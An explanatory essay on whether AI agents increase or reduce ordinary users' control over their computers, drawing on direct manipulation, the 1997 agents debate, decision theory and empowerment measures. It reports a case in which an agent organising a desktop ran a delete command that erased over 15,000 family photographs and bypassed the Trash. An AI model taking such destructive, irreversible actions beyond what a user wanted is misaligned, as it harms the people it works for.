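# Would advanced AI give ordinary users more or less control over their computers?

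## What control over a computer means and what today's interfaces give

Most people operate a computer through a graphical interface, which shows windows, menus, icons and buttons that they work with a pointer, a keyboard or a finger. The user chooses each step and the computer carries it out. With an AI agent, a system that takes actions in software on a user's behalf, the user can instead delegate, which means stating the result they want and leaving the agent to choose and carry out the steps.

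Such agents are still new to most users. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began a beta programme for one in 2024. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it presented "computer use" as a hallmark feature. Forlini (2026) judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that computer use was not yet a mainstream part of computing for most people. Most users therefore still have the older kind of control, and whether agents will leave them with more or less control depends a good deal on how control is defined.

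An ordinary chore makes this concrete. A person has 2,000 photographs in one folder and wants them sorted by event, with the duplicates deleted.

### Sorting the photographs by hand

In a graphical interface, the person opens the folder, switches to large thumbnails and sorts them by date. A run of pictures from one Saturday in June is obviously a wedding, so they draw a box around the run, make a new folder, name it and drag the pictures in, then do the same for the next run. Sorting is harder when two events fall on one day, or when pictures that arrived by message carry the wrong date. To remove duplicates, they go through the pictures again, compare the two files side by side and delete the less sharp one. At five seconds a photograph, the job takes close to three hours, and plenty of people would give up before the end. But each mistake is small, shows at once and can usually be undone.

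The name for this way of working, direct manipulation, comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* gives three criteria for it:

1. The objects and actions that matter to the task stay on view.
2. The user points, drags or presses labelled buttons, and has no complex command syntax to learn.
3. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect on the object shows immediately.

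Shneiderman argued that such interfaces let people see the effect of each action and change course when it doesn't help, and that people feel less anxious about actions they can easily reverse. He doubted that software could do as well working from a vague statement of goals, and he repeated that doubt in a well-known 1997 debate about agents.

Interfaces can be more or less direct. Johnson and Roberts (1989), in *Direct manipulation*, compare four ways of moving a circle in a drawing program: pulling it across the screen with a finger, moving it with a mouse, nudging it with the arrow keys, and typing a command. Each is less direct than the one before because it adds a layer between the hand and the circle. No design can remove every layer from file management, because the icons only represent the files.

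*Direct manipulation* is about acting on the "object of interest", but *Instrumental Interaction* (2024), a handbook chapter, points out that none of the key publications defines that phrase. This matters for the photographs because the objects on the screen are files, while the person cares about a wedding, which has no icon until somebody makes a folder for it.

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a machine that take effort to bridge. The gulf of execution lies between what the person intends and the actions the system makes available. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the system and the person's understanding of it, including whether they have reached their goal. The paper's example of the second gulf is someone who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. If the gauge shows only the current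 level, they have to keep watching it and work out the rate in their head, which a gauge showing the rate would make unnecessary.

Sorting photographs by dragging them leaves the gulf of execution fairly wide, because a simple goal like putting the wedding pictures in their own folder may take forty selections. The gulf of evaluation is narrow for any single step, since the user can see the picture land in the folder. It is wider than it looks for the whole job, because a screen of thumbnails doesn't directly show whether any duplicates remain.

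### Giving the same job to an agent

With an agent, the person connects the folder and types a sentence. Products already offer nearly this task. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) introduced an experimental agent and gave sorting vacation photos as the first example. The agent works on a separate desktop, and the user can check in, take over, or review what it has done so far. Neowin's *Copilot on Windows can now work with your local files* describes an even closer case, in which the user selects several photos and asks Copilot to straighten them and delete the duplicates.

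Claude Cowork is a current product that can, for example, sort hundreds of files into folders. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the agent analyses the user's request, makes a plan, splits complex work into subtasks, and runs code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. It reaches the user's own folder through an app on the user's computer. Progress indicators show the current step, and the user can redirect the work midway or leave and come back when it is finished.

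OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the loop that an agent follows when it works through the screen. The developer's program sends the model a task. The model typically asks for a screenshot first, then returns a batch of actions, such as clicking a certain point or typing some text. The program performs them in order and sends back a screenshot of the changed screen, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no further actions. Many agents also read what *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) calls structural context, the description behind a web page or window that identifies its buttons and text fields.

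An agent can often call a program's functions directly instead of using the screen. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives an order of preference: a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail, then a web browser, then clicking and typing on the screen, which is slower and more prone to error. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts, because one script can contain many actions and the logic for repeating them. With 2,000 photographs, a script can read the date stored in every file and find exact copies without opening a window. The model then needs to look at the pictures only where the dates aren't enough to distinguish a wedding from a christening.

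The last step of the loop is checking the result, which is easy to get wrong. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome and not rely only on the model's final answer. In the photograph job, that means counting what is in the folders.

The two halves of the job also carry different risks, and the developer guide treats them differently. An agent may move or rename files without asking again if the original request clearly allows it, but it should ask immediately before it deletes anything. Cowork likewise shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action, before it permanently deletes a file. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, this protection doesn't cover work that the agent does by operating the screen directly.

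The case of the investor Nick Davidov shows why deletion gets this attention. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reports that Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and lost a folder with 15 years of family photographs. According to the agent, a script had run a delete command on a folder wrongly treated as separate and empty. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the command deleted over 15,000 pictures and bypassed the Trash. Apple's support staff then directed Davidov to an iCloud feature that restored the files. The AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* page dates the case to 7 February 2026 and describes it as an allegation, and a single user's story doesn't show how often this happens. The same thing can happen to other users, though, because the Trash belongs to the graphical interface and a delete command that works beneath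 that interface bypasses it.

### The parts of control

Dragging and typing a sentence each give the user a kind of control that the other doesn't. A single score for control would hide this difference, so it helps to split control into six parts.

- Reach is the range of results a user can bring about. Someone who can't write a script, and who would abandon the job at photograph 300, gains reach if an agent gets the whole collection sorted.
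- Precision is how closely the result matches what the user wanted. Five nearly identical shots of a cake might count as four duplicates or as none. The owner of the photographs knows which, and "delete the duplicates" doesn't settle it.
- Visibility is how well the user can see what the system is doing and has done. Dragging shows every move. An agent may leave a record of 2,000 moves that is complete and that nobody will read; Anthropic tells users not to expect to validate every command and to watch for oddities, such as access to files they never mentioned. As Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note, sighted users can follow an agent's clicks easily, while blind users get very little feedback they can use.
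- Reversal is the ability to stop an action under way and undo a finished one. A user who notices christening pictures landing in the wedding folder can halt the job and move them back. Recovering a deleted original is possible only if something kept a copy.
- Authority is the power to set the permissions, defaults and limits under which the tool works. It covers whether the agent may delete at all, and which folders it may open. Users seldom hold all of this power, since vendors set many of the defaults, and with agents some of it can pass to websites and attackers too.
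- Independence is the ability to do the task, or leave the tool, without the assistant or its maker. Cowork needs a paid plan and an internet connection throughout the session. A user who never learned to order a folder by date has no fallback if either one lapses.

Felt control, a person's sense of having caused a result, can differ from all six. Hutchins and colleagues describe an expert user of vi, a text editor operated by terse keyboard commands, who reports simply thinking "delete that word" while his fingers type "dw". This feels direct to him. The command is still as far from the intention as it was on his first day, but practice has made the translation automatic, so he credits the editor with work he does himself. An agent could create a false sense of control in another way. Someone who approves a sensible plan and finds forty neat folders may well feel in charge of the outcome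 even though thirty photographs are in the wrong ones.

### How graphical interfaces score

Today's interfaces are strong on visibility and reversal, which Shneiderman's criteria all but require. Users can now often reverse an action even after the session ends. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users have 30 days to retrieve a deleted file, even one they deleted on another synced device, but they can't recover a file they removed permanently. Interfaces show the objects on the screen but little of what the software does with them in the background.

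Independence is fairly good because the user performs every step and can usually repeat the steps in another program. Precision is excellent for one photograph, but it depends on the user's hand and attention, which both get worse over three hours.

Today's interfaces limit what users can easily tell a computer to do. Hutchins and colleagues observed in 1985 that a script usually handles repetitive work better than direct manipulation, which also has trouble distinguishing one object from a whole class of objects. A user can easily say "every blurred picture from last summer" but has nothing to point at. They also noticed that when designers fit a system's vocabulary closely to the tasks they foresee, those tasks become easy and others become hard or impossible, as with menus. For example, Microsoft's *Group photos by people in OneDrive* describes a feature that groups pictures by face, so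 that a user can name a person and filter for her. The filter finds every photograph of that person but doesn't separate those taken at a wedding from those taken at a christening.

Designers have tried to ease this limit without giving up direct manipulation. Shneiderman discusses macros, which record and replay a series of steps, and EAGER, a system that spotted repeated sequences of actions and offered to continue them. EAGER did well on two specific tasks in a test with seven people, but the approach was hard to generalise.

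Authority is often weak as well, as the same OneDrive feature illustrates. According to Microsoft's support page, the grouped faces appear automatically once the feature reaches an account, although some regions require the user's consent first. In October 2025, a user described in Slashdot's *Microsoft's OneDrive Begins Testing Face-Recognizing AI for Photos (for Some Preview Users)* found the setting in the phone app, with a warning that they could turn it off only three times a year. When they tried, the slider moved back and an error message appeared. Windows Central's *OneDrive's AI face scanning feature suggests it can only be disabled* found that the switch on the OneDrive website could be used any number of times, and reported that Microsoft had refused to explain the limit.

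Microsoft now tells users they can turn the feature off at any time. These accounts don't establish that the company meant to mislead anyone, and a badly worded label would explain much of what they describe. Other screens are designed to mislead, with a bright button to accept and a faint link to refuse. In either case, the user can see and change the setting, but the vendor still decides its default and whether the user's change lasts.

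## The debate between direct manipulation and software agents

Even with good defaults, a graphical interface requires the user to choose every step. Interface researchers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether that was a strength. Shneiderman debated this twice in early 1997 with Pattie Maes, who had founded the Software Agents Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

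The agents in this debate were much weaker than today's. Maes used the word "agent" for software that learns a person's habits and interests, takes the initiative, and keeps running while that person does something else. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, followed links from the web page the user was viewing and pointed out those the user might like.

### The two cases

Shneiderman wanted people to understand what is on the screen and predict what the system will do, so that they can take responsibility for the result. His demonstrations showed thousands of items at once. One plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan, which the rules limited to 25. Some odd lines in the plot looked like a bug, but when his team clicked on them, they found groups of people who had come in on the same day, from the same county, on the same drug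 charge. Nobody had asked about drug raids, and Shneiderman doubted that a programmer could make an agent anticipate everything a human eye might notice.

In the paper that sets out his criteria for direct manipulation, Shneiderman argues that even occasional surprises put people off a system. They have to work out what changed, and they worry about what will change next and whether they can undo it. Asking them before each change helps but breaks their concentration. He mentions pilots who switch off automatic controls, which is suggestive, though flying a plane has little in common with searching for a film. He also thinks that people want the satisfaction of doing a job themselves, and that talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer for failures that a programmer or an operator caused.

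Shneiderman then found an example in his own autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the debate, and most of his pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on the centre of the frame, where there was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought Wexelblat might take some as its user, and the manufacturer some for a design that gave too little feedback.

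Maes had a different user in mind. Twenty years earlier, she said, most users were professionals, and every file on a computer was where its owner had put it. By 1997 many users couldn't program a video recorder, the web changed daily without their doing anything, and they had more and more to keep track of. She argued that an overloaded person eventually has to delegate, and that better interfaces wouldn't remove that need. She wouldn't repair her own engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it, because she didn't want to spend her time fixing cars.

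Critics said that using an agent means giving up all control. Maes replied that she gives up control over the details, as she does with a mechanic, and doesn't mind as long as the job is done reasonably well. In her group's Kasbah system, for example, someone selling a second-hand CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, sell within two months and hold the price until near the deadline. The agent did the haggling, but the seller still controlled the price range and the deadline.

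The comparison with a mechanic is incomplete. Drivers accept relying on a mechanic partly because they can tell whether the car starts and can go to a different garage next time. A user whose agent has filed 2,000 photographs can't check the work as easily, and may have no other agent to switch to.

### What each side conceded

In her written statement in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes predicted that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation". In person she was more moderate, and called it a misconception that agents are an alternative to direct manipulation. An agent works with an application much as the user does, so the application still needs a good interface, and users must be able to bypass the agent when they want to.

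She made two other concessions that matter more now than they did then. She agreed that agents leave people somewhat ignorant, just as someone who never repairs a car never learns how, but she saw no problem as long as help is always available. She also said she worked on tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing.

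Shneiderman conceded what he called "half a point", saying he could accept adaptive software below the surface if what the user sees stays predictable. He compared this to saving a file, when the computer makes many decisions about where on the disk to put it and the user sees only that the file is there. By the end he was suggesting that agents might mature this way, handling processes out of sight while the user works with a direct manipulation interface.

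This division works for disks because nobody cares which part of the disk holds a file. It works badly for the photograph job because the owner cares about the hidden decisions, such as which event a picture belongs to and which of two copies to delete.

Maes thought that she and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they studied different problems. He built tools for professionals with well-organised data, while she built them for casual users facing a web that nobody had organised. This explains much of the dispute, because a plot of 4,700 cases helps someone whose job is to study them but not someone choosing a film for the evening. Neither compared the two approaches directly. Shneiderman ended by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks, which researchers have since begun to do.

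### Whether users lower their own standards

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had raised a harsher objection two years before in *Agents of Alienation*. He argued that people make themselves dumb in order to make an agent look smart. In his account, they first defer to a program because its makers describe it as intelligent. They come to think of it as somewhat like a person, and then of themselves as somewhat like a computer. They then limit themselves to what the software can represent, without noticing what they have given up. His example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, whose owners went to great trouble to write simple notes and favoured tasks that fitted its database, such as "Call Mom".

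Lanier also claimed that an agent differs from an ordinary filtering program only in the mind of the user. That may have been true of software in 1995, but it isn't true of current agents. When Nick Davidov lost his family photographs, the loss didn't depend on how clever he thought the agent was. Similarly, if an agent sorts 2,000 files, anyone can count how many are in the right folders, and the user's deference to the agent doesn't change that number.

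Lanier draws a comparison with the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge can't tell it from a person. He points out that a machine might pass only because the judge has become less discerning. Counting also rules this out when someone fixes the standard before the work starts.

But many requests have no fixed standard, and Lanier's worry is still plausible for those. Suppose the owner of the photographs wants them sorted by event, and the agent sorts them by date because dates are easier to read. The owner looks at the tidy folders and decides that they wanted dates all along. An experiment could test for this effect by asking people to write down how they want their pictures sorted and then grade a set of folders. Half would be told that an intelligent agent had sorted the pictures, and half that a simple script had. If the first group graded the same folders more generously,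 the result would support Lanier's worry.

The evidence so far is indirect. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, observed in 2023 that chatbots had created a new job, the prompt engineer, who knows how to word a request to get good results. People were adapting to the machine because they were dissatisfied with its results, which is nearly the opposite of Lanier's complaint. In a later essay, *Intent by Discovery*, Nielsen predicts that users will accept substandard work after waiting 20 hours for an agent to finish, because people hate to waste time they have already spent. This could happen even with a machine that nobody thought intelligent.

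Lanier said he would be satisfied if users could see and edit what an agent does, but he thought that such an editor would leave no room for autonomy. Kasbah is a counterexample, because the seller sets the limits and the agent still haggles on its own. Lanier's demand for agents that users can inspect and edit has lasted better than his argument about autonomy. Maes's design principles called for showing users the agent's model of them. Shneiderman praised that idea and said he rarely saw anyone do it. Nielsen now asks for a place where people can inspect and correct what an AI system has recorded about them.

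### When a system should act, ask or wait

Shneiderman had complained that agents surprise people and that their questions interrupt. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to weigh these problems against each other in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz built a system called LookOut that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

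The rule behind this choice is ordinary decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the user has a certain goal, given the evidence. Each option gets a value between 0 and 1 for the case where the user has the goal and another for the case where they don't. The expected value of an option is then:

*p* × (value if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value if the user doesn't)

The system picks the option with the highest expected value. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the best option typically changes from waiting to asking at one threshold and from asking to acting at another.

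In a hypothetical version of the photograph job, an agent finds two nearly identical pictures of a cake and estimates an 80% chance that the owner wants one deleted.

| Option | Value if the owner wants it gone | Value if the owner wants to keep it | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Leave it alone | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

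Asking is the best option. With these values, the agent should leave the picture alone when *p* is below 25%, ask when *p* is between 25% and 90%, and delete it only when *p* is above 90%.

Now suppose the agent can move the picture to the Trash, where the user can recover it. A wrong guess is then only a nuisance, with a value of perhaps 0.8 instead of 0. The expected value of acting when the agent is 80% sure rises to 0.96, which is higher than the value of asking, and the threshold for acting falls from 90% to 50%. The agent can reasonably do more without asking, even though it is no more certain than before, because the user can undo its mistakes.

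The rule can also produce alarming results. If the owner is busy and hates interruptions, asking might be worth only 0.70 whatever the answer. If the agent can act only by deleting permanently, deleting scores 0.80, so the agent would erase the picture despite a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The fault is in the assigned values, since few people would rate a little clutter so badly compared with losing a family photograph. If leaving an unwanted duplicate in place were worth 0.99, the agent would need to be about 99% sure before deleting scored higher than doing nothing.

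Whoever chooses the values therefore has a good deal of authority. Horvitz gave LookOut default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. He also limited the harm from errors. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week, so that even a wrong guess left the user near the right place.

A more serious limit is that the rule accounts only for the doubts a system has. In the Davidov case, the agent reported that its script had treated the folder of photographs as empty. An agent that is nearly certain a folder is empty will calculate that deleting it is safe. OpenAI's advice that agents always ask immediately before deleting is cruder than Horvitz's calculation, but it gives some protection against confident mistakes.

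LookOut also had an easier task than current agents do, because it estimated only whether a person wanted one particular service. When someone types a request to an agent, they clearly want the service, but it may be unclear what they would count as an event or a duplicate, and the agent would need a separate probability for each of these uncertainties.

### Who is in control when the user states only a result

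*AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) divides the history of computing into three periods. In batch processing, the user handed over a complete set of instructions and came back the next day. From about 1964, users gave one command at a time and could change course after each. Nielsen includes graphical interfaces in this period. With generative AI, the user says what result they want and the computer works out how to get it. Nielsen writes that this "completely reverses the locus of control".

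His own example suggests that "reverses" describes the change in who chooses the steps, but little else. He asked an image generator for a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet with two red moons, and got four pictures within seconds. Making the same picture in Photoshop in 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands. But he didn't like the space suits and had no good way to fix them. He could produce far more than before, though with less precision, and he still set the goal and could reject the result.

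In a later, more careful essay, Nielsen says the user changes from an operator into a supervisor. The graphical interface becomes secondary, because people start work elsewhere and use the screen to inspect and correct it. He says a usable request specifies the outcome, the constraints, and the limits on what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip", for example, doesn't specify the budget or whether the agent may buy tickets. He also notes that undoing becomes harder once an agent has sent an email or booked a seat.

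Carl Pei, who runs the phone maker Nothing, expects a bigger change. 9to5Google's *Nothing CEO Carl Pei says ‘apps are going to disappear’* reports his view that agents will do the work people now do in apps. He thinks companies should build interfaces for agents to use directly, because he sees no future in agents that tap through screens made for people. Android Central's *Nothing’s Carl Pei thinks the app era is ending* (2026) describes a user who says "Get me a ride home" and leaves the agent to compare the options, choose the best and confirm it.

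The best ride could be the cheapest or the quickest, and a person who opens the app can see both before deciding. Android Central's writer worries that a phone without apps might be one big app that nobody can see into or question. Maes thought users must be able to bypass the agent, but they would lose that ability if companies came to serve agents and stopped maintaining screens for people.

Pei has a product to sell. Engadget's *Nothing's AI device debuts December 8* (2026) reports that Nothing will launch a gadget with no new screen, and notes that Humane, an earlier maker of AI gadgets, went out of business. Nothing says the device couldn't have been an app, according to Schenck's *Nothing teases a mysterious ‘AI-native product’ launch for next month* (2026).

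Meanwhile, Tilley (2026) reports that 235,800 new apps reached Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, and names AI coding tools as the likely cause. TechSpot (2026) puts the figure for the first half of the year at almost 560,000, most of them apparently of low quality. These figures don't measure how much people use the new apps, so they are weak evidence against Pei. He has himself said that a future without apps could take seven to ten years, because people love using them.

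Ilya Birman, an interface designer, thinks people will go on loving interfaces. In *Interfaces in the Age of AI*, he grants that most people used interfaces only because they had no other way to get what they needed. But people with servants, he writes, always chose which tasks to hand over, and they kept some for the pleasure, the sense of control and the sense of authorship. On this view, someone might leave duplicate photos to an agent and choose the pictures for the wedding album themselves.

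That seems right about why people delegate, but it doesn't help much in judging what is safe to delegate. People will want to hand over boring jobs, and mistakes in some of those, such as a tax return, can be costly. The comparison also assumes that the employer could still do the job or could replace the servant.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues rank systems by how much a model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people found the error by checking other systems. They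 don't oppose agents in general, and they see more promise in systems that leave people some control.

It is hard to dispute that risk rises with autonomy, but the benefits can rise too, especially for someone who can't write a script, so the argument doesn't settle how much autonomy to allow. Writing and running code is also no longer confined to exotic systems, since Claude Cowork does it to sort files. Cowork differs from the systems critics fear most in the limits around that code. Ordinary users' control depends in large part on who sets those limits and how well they hold.

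### Which premises of 1997 still hold

The biggest change since the 1997 debate is in the use of language: typing a sentence is now a normal way to instruct an agent. Neither debater expected people to run computers by talking to them. Shneiderman noted that several commercial products for typing questions in plain English had disappeared, and Maes said that speech systems often didn't understand her accent. Nielsen estimated in 2023 that half the population of rich countries can't write well enough to get good results from a chatbot, but he inferred this from research on literacy and didn't observe people using one. Some instructions, such as "Sort these by event", require little writing skill.

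Shneiderman's doubt about vague goals has proved only partly right. Agents now turn one sentence into a long series of sensible steps, which he didn't expect. But they still can't learn a preference from that sentence if the user left it out.

Shneiderman called it embarrassing that graphical interfaces, after 15 years, still had no good tools for making macros. Agents can now write scripts to do the same repetitive work. But Shneiderman wanted users to build such programs from visible actions so that they would understand them, and a user who can't read code can automate the work with an agent's script but won't understand how it works.

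Maes was right that people have more to deal with than they have attention for, and that an agent needs a good interface. Birman's complaint that he can't make sense of ChatGPT's modes, sidebars and switches is one designer's opinion, but it suggests that interfaces are still a problem. Maes's restriction to tasks where mistakes do little harm no longer applies. Current agents delete files and send messages, so the ability to undo an action matters more than it did when the worst outcome was a dull web page.

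Shneiderman and Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for software that acts on their behalf. Shneiderman linked this responsibility to being able to predict what the software will do, which is harder now. Davidov had little way of predicting what would happen when he asked for a tidy desktop.

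## What delegation should do to control in theory

Shneiderman and Maes argued about control without a way to measure it. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, offers one. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a single measure of how well placed any animal or machine is to affect its world. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. They proposed measuring how much information an animal's or machine's choices can carry into what it senses later, and they named this quantity empowerment. Simply counting the available actions would not work, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results.

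### Control measured in bits

For someone at a computer, let *A* be the actions they choose over the next few steps and *S* what they can perceive afterwards. The mutual information between the two is the number of bits that *S* gives, on average, about *A*:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)]

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses action *a*, *p*(*s*|*a*) is the probability that this action leads to result *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of that result. The sum runs over every pair of action and result. Empowerment is the highest value that this sum can reach under any way of choosing actions, which engineers call the capacity of the channel:

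Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

It is zero when nothing the person does makes a difference they can perceive. If they can bring about any of *N* distinct results without fail, it is log₂ *N* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of results.

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it measures what a person could do, whatever they actually choose. It also counts only effects that the person can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon can see this, but if the patient never perceives the result, they never learn that they have this control. Similarly, a user gains no empowerment when an agent rearranges files in a place where the user will never look. The measure therefore includes some of what the list of six parts calls visibility, as well as reach and precision.

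The following illustration uses invented numbers. A novice can reliably get 8 results from a program's menus, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An assistant accepts requests for 64 results, including those 8, but errs with probability *p*, and then delivers any of the other 63 with equal probability. Its capacity is:

log₂ 64 − *H*(*p*) − *p* log₂ 63

The term *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty about whether an error has happened, and the last term is the uncertainty about which wrong result has arrived. The assistant gives about 4.9 bits with errors in one request in ten, well above the menus, and 2.0 bits with errors in half of all requests. The assistant and the menus give the same number of bits when the error rate *p* is close to 0.35.

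An assistant could get a third of requests wrong and still score higher than menus that never fail, which seems odd. This is partly because capacity measures the best possible use of a channel over many repetitions, with codes to correct the errors, and people don't file photographs that way. The score also averages over everything the user might want. At any error rate above zero, the assistant is worse than the menu for the 8 results the menu offers, but it also gives users a chance of getting the other 56.

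If the novice keeps the menus and gains the assistant, their capacity can't fall below 3 bits, however bad the assistant is. In theory, then, an additional option never reduces control. Delegation can reduce it only if the menus disappear, the user forgets how to work them, the assistant does damage that the measure doesn't count, or the user picks the wrong tool for the job. Which tool the user picks depends on their beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, calculated from how the world really responds, from subjective empowerment, calculated from how the person believes it responds. A user who thinks the assistant errs on 1% of requests, when it errs on 40%, will choose it over menus that would have served them better.

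### What the measure leaves out

All 63 wrong results count the same in the formula. The capacity is identical whether the assistant tends to put a christening picture in the wedding folder or to erase it for good.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the user's options are useful. Klyubin and colleagues note that a creature living in total darkness would score higher if it could produce a flash that it can see, whether or not the flash did it any good. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a small proof of this, using an imaginary user with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface blocks all four goals but provides seven switches that do nothing of value. At each step the user can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes eight choices,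 or 9 bits over three steps. Another interface freezes the switches and lets the user reach every goal, but scores only 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise empowerment would therefore give the user the useless switches. The paper also cites an earlier observation that shuffling an interface's key bindings doesn't change the information passing from commands to results, even though every key now does the wrong thing.

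One remedy is to measure people's chance of getting what they want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) estimate the probability that a person would reach each goal they might have if they tried. They raise each probability to a power (they suggest 2), add the results and take the logarithm. Without their discount for delay, the menus still score 3 bits and the assistant scores 6 + 2 log₂(1 − *p*).

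| Error rate | Assistant's capacity (bits) | Assistant's score on Heitzig and Potham's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 35% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 65% | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The break-even error rate rises from about 35% to 65%, because a fair chance of reaching 64 goals counts for more than certainty of reaching 8. Between those error rates, two reasonable definitions of control give opposite answers about the same assistant, so a single number can't show whether it is an improvement. Heitzig and Potham's measure also doesn't count the harm of a wrong result, except where that result puts other goals out of reach later.

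Their measure does improve on capacity by allowing for human mistakes. As a menu grows, people choose the wrong item more often, and past some length their power falls. If a person is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other single item, the formula gives an ideal menu of 19 items. The measure also gives a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of their examples, where a person gives a mistaken command one time in ten and a delay matters little, the ideal assistant asks them to confirm once before it acts.

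Neither score shows whose permission the user's reach depends on. An assistant with a 10% error rate gives its user 4.9 bits today. If its maker withdraws it tomorrow, a user who still has the menus and remembers them drops to 3 bits, while a user who has lost or forgotten them drops to zero. Both users have the same score today, although the second depends far more on the company.

The theory also leaves out other people's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to increase one person's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Even in identical layouts, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so lack of space wasn't the only cause. These simulations are highly simplified,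 but similar conflicts arise over shared calendars and family folders. Nick Davidov, for example, told an assistant to tidy the desktop on his wife's computer.

### Training an assistant to leave decisions to the user

Researchers have nevertheless used empowerment to train assistants, because it doesn't require the assistant to know what the user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses the complaint that users of coding assistants accept a large block of code and then spend time fixing the one wrong assumption in it. It proposes that an assistant should write the parts that anyone could have predicted and stop where the user has a real choice to make.

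The researchers took attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems and cut each at a random point. A language model then estimated how predictable the text after the cut was. They trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose likelihood stayed above a set threshold. Typing predictable text gives a person little empowerment, because such text reveals little about where the program is going.

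In a test with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version limited to short suggestions. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In simulations where a language model played the programmer, one of the trained assistants more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative.

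The study is small and covers only competition programming, and people may have liked the assistant because it interrupted them less. But delegating the predictable part also suits the photograph job. An agent could file the 200 pictures taken at one church on one Saturday and leave the owner to decide about the five shots of the cake.

### The cost of delegating a job

An ordinary user is more likely to ask whether delegating is worth the trouble. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes among the features of a task the cost of validating its outcome, whether its effects can be undone, and how far success is a matter of preference. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put several of these into a model of a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. They count the costs of execution, of checking and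 of redoing the work when a check finds an error, plus the loss from failure. They don't charge for stating the task, which matters to someone who has to explain what counts as a duplicate. With that added, and in simplified form, the expected cost of delegating is:

*S* + *V* + *qcR* + *q*(1 − *c*)*L*

*S* is the effort of stating the task, *V* is the effort of checking the result, and *R* is the effort of repairing an error. *q* is the expected number of errors, *c* is the share of them that the check catches, and *L* is the loss from each one it misses. Delegation is worthwhile when the total is less than the effort of doing the job by hand.

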